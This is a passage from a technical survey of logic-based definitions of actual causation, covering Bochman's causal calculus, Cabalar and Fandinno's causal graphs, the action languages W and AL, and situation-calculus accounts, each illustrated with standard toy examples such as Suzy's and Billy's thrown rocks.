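*Death* = *Arsenic* ∨ (¬*Arsenic* ∧ *Strychnine*)

The two are equivalent, since the victim dies in exactly the same combinations of circumstances under each. But strychnine may have helped to kill the victim in the first case, while it did nothing in the second. The cases differ when written as laws, because the second has a strychnine mechanism that arsenic can block. If causation is judged only by the process, strychnine is not a cause in the second case because its mechanism never ran.

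The same approach settles the coffee story. Assassin's poison triggered the mechanism that killed Victim, and Backup's mechanism never started. This is true whether Backup's reliability *r* is 0.2 or 1, so the defence that Vennekens and Beckers offered in 2012 is no longer needed.

Kueffner (2021), in *A comprehensive Survey of the Actual Causality Literature*, found 32 distinct definitions of actual causation and compared four in detail, including the 2019 version of the CP-logic definition. To use this definition, the modeller must supply more information than any of Halpern and Pearl's definitions require, because someone has to specify which conditions trigger a mechanism and which merely allow it to run. The effects alone do not always reveal this. If Bodyguard stands by with an antidote and does nothing, the poison triggers the death and the missing antidote allows it. An equation for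 the death treats the two conditions alike, and an observer who records only who poisoned what and who died could not tell them apart.

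## Causal rules and derivations: Bochman, Cabalar and Fandinno

The CP-logic definitions require a record of how events unfolded, whereas the definition in Bochman's *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (2018) requires only a set of causal rules and the facts that were true in the end. Bochman defines a cause as a fact that is a necessary part of a derivation of the effect. Cabalar, Fandinno and Fink (2014), in *Causal Graph Justifications of Logic Programs*, take a similar approach with logic programs, attaching to each true atom the derivations that support it. Neither approach considers what would have happened without the cause.

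### The causal calculus

Bochman works in the causal calculus, which Norman McCain and Hudson Turner introduced in 1997 for reasoning about actions and change. Its rules have the form *A* ⇒ *B*, read as "*A* causes *B*", where *A* and *B* are propositional formulas. The arrow differs from ordinary implication in that *A* ⇒ *A* does not hold automatically, so a fact does not cause itself unless the modeller adds a rule to that effect.

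A set of rules Δ allows a state of affairs only if everything that the true facts cause is itself true, and everything true has a cause. Bochman takes the second requirement from Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason. Formally, for a set of propositions *u*, let Δ(*u*) contain every *B* for which Δ has a rule *A* ⇒ *B* with *A* in *u*. A consistent set *u* is an *exact model* of Δ if

*u* = Th(Δ(*u*))

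where Th adds all logical consequences. An exact model that settles the truth or falsity of every atom is a *causal world*.

Unlike in a logic program, falsehoods need causes too, so ¬*A* needs a cause as much as *A* does. This makes it easy to translate structural models with two-valued variables, which Bochman and Vladimir Lifschitz did in 2015. Each equation *A* = *F* becomes two rules:

- *F* ⇒ *A*
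- ¬*F* ⇒ ¬*A*

Each exogenous atom *A* gets the rules *A* ⇒ *A* and ¬*A* ⇒ ¬*A*, so neither value needs further explanation. The causal worlds are then the solutions of the equations.

One can derive new rules from old ones. For example, if *B* ⇒ *C* and *A* logically entails *B*, then *A* ⇒ *C*. Two further principles matter for what follows:

- **Cut.** If *A* ⇒ *B* and *A* ∧ *B* ⇒ *C*, then *A* ⇒ *C*.
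- **Or.** If *A* ⇒ *C* and *B* ⇒ *C*, then *A* ∨ *B* ⇒ *C*.

Cut lets one chain rules, and Or lets one reason by cases. Bochman calls inference *causal* if it allows both Cut and Or, and *regular* if it allows Cut but not Or.

### Active rules and the definition

A rule is active in a causal world α if all its conditions are true in α. The active rules form the *actual sub-theory*. A fact *l*₀ is an actual cause of a fact *l* in α if there is a set *L* of facts true in α such that:

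1. *l*₀ and *L* together yield *l* by causal inference from the active rules;
2. *L* alone does not.

This is the NESS test, with "sufficient" defined as derivability from active rules. The second condition removes *l*₀ from the premises without supposing that it was false, so we do not need to work out what would have happened instead.

In the bottle story, the model with separate variables for the two hits turns into eight rules.

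| Equation | Rules | Active when both children throw |
|---|---|---|
| *SH* = *ST* | *ST* ⇒ *SH* | yes |
| | ¬*ST* ⇒ ¬*SH* | no |
| *BH* = *BT* ∧ ¬*SH* | *BT*, ¬*SH* ⇒ *BH* | no |
| | ¬*BT* ⇒ ¬*BH* | no |
| | *SH* ⇒ ¬*BH* | yes |
| *BS* = *SH* ∨ *BH* | *SH* ⇒ *BS* | yes |
| | *BH* ⇒ *BS* | no |
| | ¬*SH*, ¬*BH* ⇒ ¬*BS* | no |

The exogenous rules for the two throws make no difference here. The rules *ST* ⇒ *SH* and *SH* ⇒ *BS* together give *ST* ⇒ *BS*. The active rules do not yield *BS* without premises, so Suzy's throw and her hit are both causes of the shattering. No active rule leads from Billy's throw to anything else, so his throw is not a cause.

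The restriction to active rules is essential because, with all eight rules, one can derive *BT* ⇒ *BS* by cases. If Suzy throws, her rock breaks the bottle, and if she doesn't, Billy's does. This is correct as a general claim, since a throw by Billy guarantees a broken bottle, but Suzy did throw, so the second case never happened. Bochman proves that one gets the same verdicts by keeping all the rules and giving up Or. On this view, reasoning by cases is legitimate for general causation but not for actual causation.

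Giving up Or also allows a model of the bottle without the two hits:

- *ST* ⇒ *BS*
- *BT*, ¬*ST* ⇒ *BS*
- ¬*ST*, ¬*BT* ⇒ ¬*BS*

When both children throw, only the first rule is active, so again only Suzy's throw is a cause. The corresponding equation, *BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT*, is symmetric in the two throws. With Or, the second rule is interchangeable with *BT* ⇒ *BS*, but regular inference distinguishes them. The rules can therefore express a difference that the equation cannot, much as separate laws did for the arsenic and the strychnine.

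The simpler model, however, relies on the rule "Billy's throw breaks the bottle if Suzy does not throw", which is hardly a general law about rocks. It holds only because Suzy's rock happened to be first, so the objection that Gelfond and colleagues raise against the equation for Billy's hit applies here as well.

### Why the form of the rules matters

Logically equivalent sets of rules can lead to different verdicts, so Bochman imposes two restrictions. Each rule must be *clausal*, leading from a list of atoms or negated atoms to a single atom or negated atom. For example, *SH* ∨ *BH* ⇒ *BS* has to be split into two rules. Also, no rule may follow from the others by causal inference.

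The first restriction keeps out disjunctive conditions, which would make any fact a cause of anything that has a cause. Suppose *l*₀ causes *l* with the help of *L*, and let *r* be any other true fact. The disjunction ¬*r* ∨ *l*₀ is true because *l*₀ is. Together with *r* it entails *l*₀, so *r*, the disjunction and *L* yield *l*, while the disjunction and *L* alone do not. If the disjunction could serve as one of the supporting facts, *r* would pass the test. For example, if Suzy's throw broke the bottle on a Tuesday, then "it was not Tuesday or Suzy threw" is true, and using it as a supporting fact would make Tuesday a cause of the shattering. Halpern and Pass had to restrict disjunctions in their version of the modified definition for much the same reason.

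The case for the second restriction is a story in which somebody pushes Jones in front of a truck, which hits and kills him. Without the push, a bus would have hit and killed him. With *P* for the push, *T* for the truck, *B* for the bus, *H* for the hit and *D* for the death, the relevant rules are:

- *P*, *T* ⇒ *H*
- ¬*P*, *B* ⇒ *H*
- *H* ⇒ *D*

The first and third rules are active, so the push and the truck are causes of the death and the bus is not. The first two rules imply *T*, *B* ⇒ *H* by Or, since Jones gets hit when both vehicles are coming, whether or not anyone pushes him. This rule is true but does not describe a third way of being hit. If a modeller adds it anyway, it is active and the bus becomes a cause, because the truck and bus together now yield the death and the truck alone does not.

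Bochman treats each rule as an autonomous mechanism, which is why a redundant rule does harm. But ruling out redundancy does not always determine which rules to write. In the short bottle model, either *BT* ⇒ *BS* or *BT*, ¬*ST* ⇒ *BS* gives a set without redundancy, and the verdict on Billy depends on which is chosen. Bochman accepts this sensitivity and suggests that it may be inherent in actual causation, since counterfactual accounts also restrict what can be a cause.

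### How far the verdicts agree with Halpern's

Bochman announced a proof that, with practically one exception, every cause under this definition is at least part of a cause under Halpern's modified definition. The exception is the coffee story in which Assassin holds back. Bochman counts holding back as a cause of the death because it led Backup to act. By Halpern's theorem about parts of causes, the agreement also holds for the original and updated definitions.

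The converse does not hold, because some but-for causes are not causes under Bochman's definition. His example is a story about two switches and an electric shock. Beckers also objected that the definition is not transitive, but Bochman has a reasonable defence. In one example, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition. They turn the flame purple only in combination with the fire, and the fire alone would suffice for the ignition, so the salts are never a necessary part of any set that is sufficient for the ignition.

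The missing but-for causes are harder to defend. Reviewing Bochman's *A Logical Theory of Causality* (2021), Jiji Zhang (2022) tests the definition from its chapter on actual causation on an example in which a student's thesis passes if and only if two professors approve it, and the second always copies the first. With *p* and *q* for the two approvals and *r* for the pass, the rules are *p* ⇒ *q* and *p* ∧ *q* ⇒ *r*. Zhang thinks the second professor's approval is clearly a cause of the pass. But Cut yields *p* ⇒ *r* from these rules, which makes *q* redundant. If an intervention makes the second professor reject the thesis, the thesis fails under the original rules but passes under *p* ⇒ *q* and *p* ⇒ *r*, which regular inference treats as equivalent to them.

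Zhang suggests giving up Cut and keeping Or. Without Cut, one cannot derive *ST* ⇒ *BS* from *ST* ⇒ *SH* and *SH* ⇒ *BS*. In the model with the hits, Suzy's throw would cause her hit, and her hit would cause the shattering, but her throw would not cause the shattering. One could make her throw a cause again by counting a cause of a cause as a cause, but the potassium salts would then cause the ignition.

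Zhang also objects to how Bochman's definition handles redundancy. Suppose *L* alone produces an effect by one mechanism, and *l* and *L* together produce it by another. If both mechanisms ran, one might want to say that *l* contributed. Bochman's definition excludes *l* because *L* already suffices, which makes the second rule redundant. Zhang concludes that the NESS approach presupposes that a cause must make some difference. If that is right, a derivation-based definition is less independent of the counterfactual tradition than it appears.

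In *Actual Causality in Contextual Abduction*, Sonny, Saptawijaya and Damanik (2020) automated a related NESS test. They translated structural equations into a logic program and searched for minimal sets of exogenous facts that explain the effect and match what happened. On eight stories from the literature, including the bottle, the loader and the push, their procedure mostly agreed with Bochman. It can only return exogenous facts as causes, so it cannot return Suzy's hit.

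### Causal graphs as values

Bochman's definition gives a yes or no for each candidate cause, without recording the derivation. In the semantics of Cabalar, Fandinno and Fink, an atom's value is the set of ways the program derives it, instead of just "true". Each rule has a label, so the value shows which rules contributed and in what order.

In their example, one law punishes drunk driving and another punishes resisting arrest. A third rule turns punishment into imprisonment. Somebody has driven drunk and resisted arrest:

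- *l*: *punish* ← *drive*, *drunk*
- *m*: *punish* ← *resist*
- *e*: *prison* ← *punish*
- *d*: *drive*
- *k*: *drunk*
- *r*: *resist*

A *causal graph* is a graph whose points are labels and whose arrows show which rule applications fed into which. The atom *prison* has two:

- *d* → *l*, *k* → *l* and *l* → *e*
- *r* → *m* and *m* → *e*

Three operations build such values. The product *G* ∗ *H* merges two graphs and represents joint causes. The sum *G* + *H* lists alternatives. The application *G* · *H* puts everything in *G* before everything in *H*, and unlike the other two it depends on the order. To apply a rule, one multiplies the values of its conditions and then applies its label. If several rules derive the same atom, one adds up the results. In the example this gives:

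- *punish* = (*d* ∗ *k*) · *l* + *r* · *m*
- *prison* = (*d* ∗ *k*) · *l* · *e* + *r* · *m* · *e*

The conjunctive forest fire likewise gets the value (*lightning* ∗ *match*) · *f*, and the disjunctive one gets *lightning* · *f*₁ + *match* · *f*₂. A false atom has the value 0. The value 1 stands for truth that needs no explanation. A modeller who doesn't want to trace a rule can leave it unlabelled, which is the same as labelling it 1.

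A sum drops any graph that contains a smaller one deriving the same atom. This matters when rules form a loop. If *punish* and *sentence* are synonyms and each derives the other, a derivation could repeat the loop forever, but each repetition produces a larger graph, which the sum drops. Cabalar and colleagues prove that, for programs without "not" in which every rule has its own label, the remaining graphs correspond exactly to the proofs of the atom without unnecessary steps. So one can find all these proofs by algebra, starting with 0 for every atom and recalculating the values until they stop changing.

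Conditions with "not" add nothing to a graph. Suppose that punishment leads to prison unless the case is abnormal, and that a pardon, a revoked sentence or diplomatic immunity would each make it abnormal. The rule becomes *prison* ← *punish*, not *abnormal*. If nothing derives *abnormal*, the condition has the value 1, and *prison* has the same two graphs as before. Cabalar and colleagues argue that nobody goes to prison *because* of not being a diplomat, and that otherwise every new exception would lengthen the list of causes. As a result, an omission, such as a doctor's failure to treat a patient who dies, cannot be a cause unless the modeller introduces an atom for it. In Bochman's calculus, ¬*A* needs causes and can also be a cause.

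### Necessary and contributory causes

Once the derivations are values, rules can refer to them. Fandinno adds conditions such as "*suzy* necessary for *accident*" to the bodies of rules, so that a program can contain the rule

*fine*(*suzy*) ← *suzy* necessary for *accident*

An agent's actions are *necessary* for an outcome if every graph in the outcome's value contains at least one of them, and they *contributed* to it if at least one graph does. Suzy gets the fine if hers is the only oil on the road. If somebody else also spilled oil, her act contributed but was not necessary, and the program no longer derives the fine.

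"Necessary" here means necessary to the derivations that exist, which is a weaker requirement than the but-for test. Assassin's deed is necessary for Victim's death in this sense, although it fails the but-for test.

Fandinno tries both notions on a firing squad. John loads Suzy's gun, Billy loads his own, and both shoot the prisoner. The death has the value

(*load*(*john*) · *r*₃ ∗ *shoot*(*suzy*)) · *r*₁ + *shoot*(*billy*) · *r*₂

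No agent appears in both graphs, so none was necessary, but all three contributed. Fandinno uses this distinction to assign long prison sentences for being a necessary cause and short ones for contributing.

Fandinno remarks that necessary causes resemble causes on Halpern's modified definition but leaves the formal relation open. In this example they match closely. The necessity test applies to sets of actions. The two shots together pass it, and so do John's loading and Billy's shot together. These are also the two conjunctions that the modified definition counts as causes, and each agent's act is part of at least one of them.

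The match can fail when the program includes a default. Suppose that Suzy's gun was broken and John repaired it. The program has the same form as before, with *repair* in place of *load*, so John contributed. But if we add an unlabelled rule that guns work unless broken, the atom for a working gun gets the value 1, which absorbs the graph that mentions the repair, so John no longer counts as having contributed. Fandinno regards this as the intuitive result, since causes are usually departures from a norm. It is odd in this story, however, because the gun was broken. The example program omits that fact, and the default would not apply if it were included.

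### Enablers and inhibitors

Because "not" leaves no trace, a causal graph omits some facts on which the outcome depended. Cabalar and Fandinno (2016), in *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs*, put these back without calling them causes. In their example, an enemy has drugged James Bond's drink. The drug paralyses him unless he has had the antidote, which he gets every day except on holidays, and today is a holiday:

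- *r*₁: *paralysis* ← *drug*, not *antidote*
- *r*₂: *antidote* ← not *holiday*
- *drug*
- *holiday*

Bond would not be paralysed if it were an ordinary day, so the paralysis depends on the holiday as well as on the drug. But only the drug produced it. Cabalar and Fandinno add a negation ∼ to the algebra and let "not *A*" have the value ∼*A*. The calculation then runs as follows:

- *antidote* = ∼*holiday* · *r*₂
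- not *antidote* = ∼(∼*holiday* · *r*₂) = ∼∼*holiday* + ∼*r*₂
- *paralysis* = (∼∼*holiday* ∗ *drug*) · *r*₁ + (∼*r*₂ ∗ *drug*) · *r*₁

A label without negation is a productive cause, a label with two negations is an *enabler*, and a label with one is an *inhibitor*. The first term of the last line therefore means that the drug caused the paralysis and the holiday enabled it. The second contains an inhibitor, so it describes a derivation that failed. The drug would have sufficed if the rule about daily antidotes had not existed. An atom is true if and only if it has a term without inhibitors.

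The distinction between enablers and causes requires that ∼∼*holiday* differ from *holiday*. In classical logic the two negations cancel, so the enabler would become a cause. This happens in why-not provenance, an earlier method for debugging logic programs. Cabalar and Fandinno show that why-not provenance is their algebra with classical negation and without the order of the rules.

They also apply the algebra to the bottle. One rule covers every thrower and every moment: the bottle is shattered at time *t* + 1 if somebody throws at time *t* and it is not yet shattered. Two further rules keep the bottle as it was if nothing changes it. With Suzy throwing at time 0 and Billy at time 1, the value for "shattered at time 2" is

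*suzy*₀ · *s*₁ + (∼*suzy*₀ ∗ *billy*₁) · *s*₂ + (∼*s*₁ ∗ *billy*₁) · *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the labels of the rule at the two moments. Suzy's throw is the only productive cause. The second term shows that Billy's throw would have shattered the bottle if hers had not come first, so the backup appears in the result although no step of the calculation supposed her throw away.

Cabalar and Fandinno object to the equation for Billy's hit on the same grounds as Gelfond and colleagues, and add that with *N* throwers in a row, the equation for the last thrower's hit would have to include the *N* − 1 hits before it. Halpern and Pearl's moment-by-moment model avoids this because it also uses one pattern for every throw.

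Whether a condition counts as a cause or an enabler depends on how the modeller writes the rules. If *r*₁ had the positive condition *unprotected*, and another rule derived *unprotected* from *holiday*, the holiday would be a productive cause of the paralysis. The modeller has to decide beforehand which conditions produce the effect, as with the triggers in the later work on CP-logic.

### From causal graphs to xclingo

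The number of derivations can grow exponentially, which makes reading them all impractical. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023) illustrate this in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* with a row of *n* hills, each with a captain and two riflemen. The riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot. Either rifleman's shot can explain the next captain's signal or, on the last hill, the prisoner's death, so there are 2ⁿ explanations. Ten hills give 31 true atoms and 1,024 explanations.

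Their remedy is to produce explanations one at a time. In a *support graph*, each true atom is labelled with one rule that derives it, no two atoms share a label, and an arrow runs to each atom from every positive condition of its rule. A support graph without cycles is an explanation. The prison program has two explanations, with *punish* labelled *l* in one and *m* in the other. Cabalar and Muñiz generate these graphs with a second logic program, so a user can ask for one, several or all of the explanations, or state a preference among them.

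The tool xclingo uses support graphs to explain the results of answer set programs, which are logic programs whose solutions are sets of atoms. According to *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of such tools, programmers can attach messages in ordinary language to the rules that xclingo uses in its explanations. The tool can explain only atoms that are true in the solution, so it can explain why one person is in prison but not why another is free. The algebra with inhibitors can answer the second question. A support graph by itself is also not enough to determine what counts as a cause. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025) applies the same graphs to rules with alternative results.

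### Causes that go in circles

Bochman requires everything true to have a cause, which is weaker than requiring it to have a derivation. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, show the difference with two neighbouring houses. A fire in either house spreads to the other, and no fire has started in either house. Bochman's calculus still allows a causal world in which both are on fire, because each fire is caused by the other. By Bochman's definition, each fire would also be an actual cause of the other. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) makes the same criticism.

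The repair is to require that every explanation start from premises outside the model, such as a house starting to burn, or from the default that an atom is false. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that, with this requirement, the worlds that a set of causal rules allows are exactly the stable models of the corresponding logic program. For the programs in this section, a stable model is a set of true atoms in which each has a non-circular derivation. They call the translation between the two formalisms the Bochman transformation.

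Some logic programs make no sense when read causally. Suppose that pests survive hot weather and stay in a field unless the farmer applies poison, and that a farmer who is not ecological applies poison if there are pests. If it is hot and the farmer is not ecological, pests lead to poison, poison removes the pests, and without pests there is no poison. The program then has no stable model, which would mean that the farmer's habits can rule out hot weather. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that this cannot happen if no cycle of rules passes through a "not", and that such programs also predict the effects of interventions correctly.

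## Action languages: putting time and order into the story

Cabalar and Fandinno's rule for the bottle gives each throw a time, so changing two facts can make Billy throw first. But the usual story says only whose rock arrived first, and Suzy's might have done so because she threw earlier, stood closer or threw harder. Gelfond and colleagues think that actual causation is still unsolved partly because formal models leave out background knowledge of this kind, above all about time. They add that people have clearer intuitions about a story in words than about its formal version, so the formal version should stay as close to the words as possible.

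In *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) remark that most work on actual causation describes everything as events. They therefore use an action language, a formal language for describing how actions change the world. Action languages separate the state of the world, such as a bottle being whole, from the actions that change it.

### The language W

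Gelfond and colleagues call their language W and base it on answer set programming. The background theory consists of named causal mechanisms of the form

*m*: *f*(*I*) = *y* ← *body*, ¬*ab*(*m*, *I*)

If the conditions in the body hold, mechanism *m* gives *f* the value *y* at time step *I*. The last condition means that nothing abnormal has disabled *m* at that step. In W, this condition holds unless there is information to the contrary, so every mechanism works by default. Any action in the body must come before the result.

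Action languages call properties that can change over time *fluents*. Some fluents are inertial, meaning they keep their value until an action changes it. For example, a broken bottle stays broken without a separate rule.

The scenario gives the initial values of the inertial fluents and lists what people deliberately did, what they deliberately refused to do and what somebody observed. For the bottle, one mechanism covers every throw *A*, whoever makes it (slightly shortened here):

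*m*₀(*A*): *broken*(*I*) ← *occurs*(*A*, *I* − *D*), *duration*(*A*) = *D*, ¬*broken*(*I* − 1), ¬*ab*(*m*₀(*A*), *I*)

A throw with a flight time of *D* steps breaks the bottle *D* steps later, provided that the bottle is still whole just before. The scenario, with *a*₁ for Suzy's throw and *a*₂ for Billy's, is:

- init(¬*broken*)
- do(*a*₁, *t*₁)
- do(*a*₂, *t*₂)
- *t*₁ + *duration*(*a*₁) < *t*₂ + *duration*(*a*₂)

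The symbols *t*₁ and *t*₂ are *abstract time steps*, which stand for unspecified times in the story. The inequality means only that Suzy's rock arrives first, whatever the reason. An *interpretation* replaces the symbols with numbers that fit the scenario. In one interpretation, Billy throws at step 0 and his rock needs five steps, while Suzy throws at step 3 and hers needs one. Her rock arrives at step 4 and his at step 5, although he threw first.

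### From proofs to causes

The definition looks for the causes of a change, such as an inertial fluent's taking a value that it did not have one step earlier. In the interpretation just given, the bottle's being broken at step 4 is a change, but its being broken at step 5 is not. The definition has five parts:

1. **Proof.** A proof derives the change from the scenario by means of the rules, including the rules for inertia, and contains no superfluous steps.
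2. **Tight proof.** A proof is tight if no other proof of the same change makes do with only some of its causal mechanisms. Inertia does not count as a causal mechanism, so a proof in which a fact simply persists is preferable to one that adds a mechanism to re-establish it.
3. **Causal chain.** A causal chain from step *i* consists of the deliberate actions that a tight proof uses from step *i* onwards, at least one of them at *i* itself, together with the mechanisms it uses after *i* and the change.
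4. **Inflection point.** Step *i* is a candidate if a causal chain leads from *i* to the change, both in the full scenario and after one deletes all deliberate actions later than *i*. A candidate is an inflection point if it has a chain that no chain from an earlier candidate wholly contains.
5. **Deliberate cause.** A set of deliberate actions is a cause of the change if it contains exactly the deliberate actions of some causal chain from an inflection point.

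An inflection point is roughly the moment from which the outcome will follow even if nobody deliberately does anything more. The second part keeps a railway engineer's flip of a switch from counting as a cause of the train's arrival.

In the example, the only proof that the bottle breaks at step 4 uses Suzy's throw at step 3, the fact that the bottle has stayed whole until then, and the mechanism *m*₀. Billy's throw cannot appear in any proof of this change because his rock would arrive at step 5, when the mechanism would apply only if the bottle were still whole at step 4. The causal chain therefore runs from Suzy's throw through *m*₀ to the broken bottle. Deleting everything after step 3 leaves this chain intact, so step 3 is an inflection point and her throw is the only cause.

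Other numbers give the same result as long as her rock arrives first. This matters because an action in a scenario with abstract time steps counts as a cause only if it is a cause under every interpretation. Replacing "<" with ">" in the last line of the scenario makes Billy the cause, without changing the mechanism or the rest of the scenario.

One can also use the language to look for an action missing from the record. Suppose the bottle was whole at step 0, somebody saw it broken at step 2, and the scenario mentions no throw. Suzy's rock takes two steps to arrive and Billy's takes four. In W, unrecorded actions normally do not happen, but rare exceptions are allowed to explain an observation that would otherwise be impossible. Here the only explanation is that Suzy threw at step 0. If somebody had first seen the broken bottle at step 3, Suzy could have thrown at step 0 or step 1, but Billy's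 rock still could not have arrived in time.

The answers depend on whether a scenario records a deliberate action or only an observation. *Causal Analysis of Events Occurring in Trajectories of Dynamic Domains*, Gelfond and Balai's earlier version of the approach, uses the example of a firing squad in which a court orders an execution, a captain passes on the order and two guards shoot. If the scenario records that one guard deliberately fired without an order, the other guard did not fire. If it records only the observation that one guard fired, the explanation is that the court gave the order, so the other guard fired too.

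### An order to throw, and a throw that needs aiming

In one variant of the bottle story, a stronger girl orders both children to throw, and Suzy's rock again arrives first. Gelfond and colleagues add a mechanism by which an order makes its recipient act at the specified time. The scenario now lists two orders at step 0 and no throws, since the throws follow from the orders. The only causal chain starts with the order to Suzy and passes through her throw, so the order to Suzy caused the shattering and the order to Billy did not.

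If Suzy refuses, her refusal goes into the scenario as a deliberate action and overrides the mechanism. Billy's rock breaks the bottle a little later, and the order to Billy is the cause. If both refuse, the bottle stays whole.

It makes sense to count the order as a cause, but Suzy's throw no longer counts as one, because only deliberate actions qualify and in the model her throw is a reaction to the order. Gelfond and colleagues call her throw the immediate cause, as distinct from the deliberate cause. Still, it is odd that Suzy acts deliberately when she refuses but not when she obeys. A court trying the gang in Rosenberg and Glymour's example would be unlikely to accept that distinction from the followers.

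In another variant, Suzy hits the bottle only if she aims first. She aims, then throws and breaks it, while Billy watches. The throw is now the only deliberate cause. The moment of aiming is not a candidate inflection point, because deleting everything after it removes the throw, and the bottle survives. The moment of the throw is an inflection point, but the chain that starts there leaves out earlier actions. Gelfond and colleagues agree that the aiming was necessary but exclude it because nobody could have predicted, when she aimed, that the bottle would shatter.

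A reader may well dispute this, because the bottle would not have broken without the aiming. The aiming is therefore a but-for cause, and all three Halpern–Pearl definitions count it as a cause. It is also unclear why a cause should make its effect predictable. Suppose a vault opens only after two clerks have each turned a key, and they do so a minute apart. By the definition in W, only the later clerk caused the vault to open. If they had turned their keys at the same moment, the cause would have been both turns together. The delay means the earlier clerk no longer counts as a cause, although that clerk's key was just as necessary. The definition seems better suited to finding the act that made the outcome certain than to finding everything that brought it about. Gelfond and colleagues plan to add other causal relations to the language.

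### Supporting events

LeBlanc (2018), in *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change*, gives acts like the aiming a place of their own. The approach uses an action language called AL, whose laws say what an event causes under given conditions, which facts always accompany others, and when an event is impossible. A scenario is a sequence of events, and the laws turn it into a path of alternating states and events. LeBlanc reads the causes off this path without asking what would have happened otherwise:

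- A *transition event* is one before which the outcome did not fully hold and after which it did.
- An event *ensures* a fact if it is the most recent event to have made that fact true.
- An *outcome supporting event* ensured some part of the outcome that the transition event did not itself produce.
- A *transition supporting event* ensured a condition that the transition event needed in order to happen or to have its effect.

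In LeBlanc's opening example, Suzy loads a gun and shoots a turkey. The shot is the transition event. The loading is a transition supporting event, because the shot would not have killed the turkey without it. If the gun was loaded from the start, no event in the story loaded it, so the shot has no supporting event. Suzy's aiming at the bottle would likewise support her throw. The first clerk's turn of the key would support the second clerk's turn, which seems fairer than leaving the first clerk out.

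LeBlanc also separates direct from indirect effects. If an event makes *C* true, and *B* holds whenever *C* does, the event causes *B* indirectly. LeBlanc's later dissertation, *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning about Actions and Change*, includes a sound and complete implementation in answer set programming, meaning it finds all the explanations the theory allows and no others.

However, the events must be in a definite order, and each takes effect in the next state. This is enough if one treats a throw and its hit as a single event, but it is awkward when Billy throws first and Suzy's faster rock overtakes his. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that a language needs processes with a duration to represent late pre-emption in which nothing interrupts the backup but it never has its effect. The flight times in W provide such durations.

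### Working backwards in the situation calculus

In 2018, Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski proposed a definition that traces causes further back through the sequence of events than LeBlanc's and counts everything identified this way as a cause. They use the situation calculus, an old and widely used logic of action in which a *situation* is a history of actions from some starting point. One set of axioms specifies when each action is possible, and another specifies exactly when each fluent changes.

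The definition relies on *regression*, which takes a condition φ and an action α and returns the weakest condition that must hold before α for φ to hold after it. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, state a version that works as follows:

1. Find the action after which φ went from false to true and stayed true until the end of the history. This action is an *achievement cause* of φ.
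2. Cut the history off just before that action. Replace φ with the condition that had to hold at that point for the action to be possible and to bring about φ.
3. Repeat with the shorter history and the new condition, until the condition is one that held from the start.

Their example is a driverless car whose collision-avoidance system hackers can corrupt. Once the system is corrupted, any turn damages the car. The car drives from *I* to *J* and turns there, a hacker corrupts the system, and the car drives on to *K* and turns again. Working backwards from the damage gives four causes.

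| Condition to explain | Action that made it true |
|---|---|
| The car is damaged | the turn at *K* |
| The car is at *K*, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged | the drive from *J* to *K* |
| The car is at *J*, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged | the hack |
| The car is at *J* | the drive from *I* to *J* |
| The car is at *I* | none, since this was true at the start |

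The turn at *J* is not a cause, because the system was still sound when the car turned. The hack is a cause, as it should be, even though the damage came two actions later. Suzy's aiming also counts as a cause of the shattering under this definition, and both clerks' key turns count as causes too. A drawback of the definition is its long list of causes, which includes the drive from *I* to *J*. The car had to reach *K* by some route, but few people would say that this drive caused the damage.

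Batusov and Soutchanski also define *maintenance causes*, which are actions that protected an effect from a threat to undo it. Unlike achievement causes, these require a counterfactual about what the threat would otherwise have done. Khan and Soutchanski report that achievement causes are together sufficient for the effect but may not be necessary, because a pre-empted backup could have produced it instead. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) connects the definition to the other tradition by proving that a counterfactual version finds every cause in the Batusov–Soutchanski chain, and sometimes more.

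Khan and Soutchanski add an account of what an agent knows about causes. An agent may know every action in a history and still not know which of them was the cause. For example, if the car's system had been corrupt initially, the same five actions would have damaged the car at *J*, and the turn there would have been a cause. An observer who is unsure about the system's initial state can't tell which turn caused the damage. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) extends the approach to actions with more than one possible outcome.

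### Causes of continuous change

In all these definitions, an effect starts at a definite step. But temperatures and speeds change gradually, and may pass a critical value long after the action responsible, with irrelevant actions in between. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends the situation-calculus definition to such cases. Halpern and Spencer Peters had already extended structural models to variables indexed by continuous time, but did not define actual causation for them.

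Khan and colleagues define only the *primary cause*, which in the discrete case is the action found in step 1 above. In the continuous case, a quantity changes in a way that depends on which *context* is active, and no two contexts can be active at once. One finds the primary cause in two stages:

- The *achievement situation* is the earliest interval between two actions by the end of which the effect holds, and after which it continues to hold.
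- The primary cause is the action that switched on the context active in that interval.

Their example is a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. The temperature rises by 35 degrees a second if only the coolant pipe has ruptured, by 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened. The effect to explain is the core reaching 1,000 degrees.

| Second | Action | Core temperature at that moment |
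|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22, so the achievement situation is the interval from 20 to 26. The measurement at the start of this interval does not affect the temperature. The active context is the combination of both faults, which began when the cooling system failed, so that failure is the primary cause.

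The rupture was just as necessary. Without it, the core would have been at only 555 degrees by second 26. The rupture came first, so it is not the primary cause. It would have been if the two faults had occurred in the opposite order. This is the same problem as with the two clerks, but it is less troubling here because calling one cause "primary" leaves room for others. Khan and colleagues have not yet defined indirect causes for continuous change.

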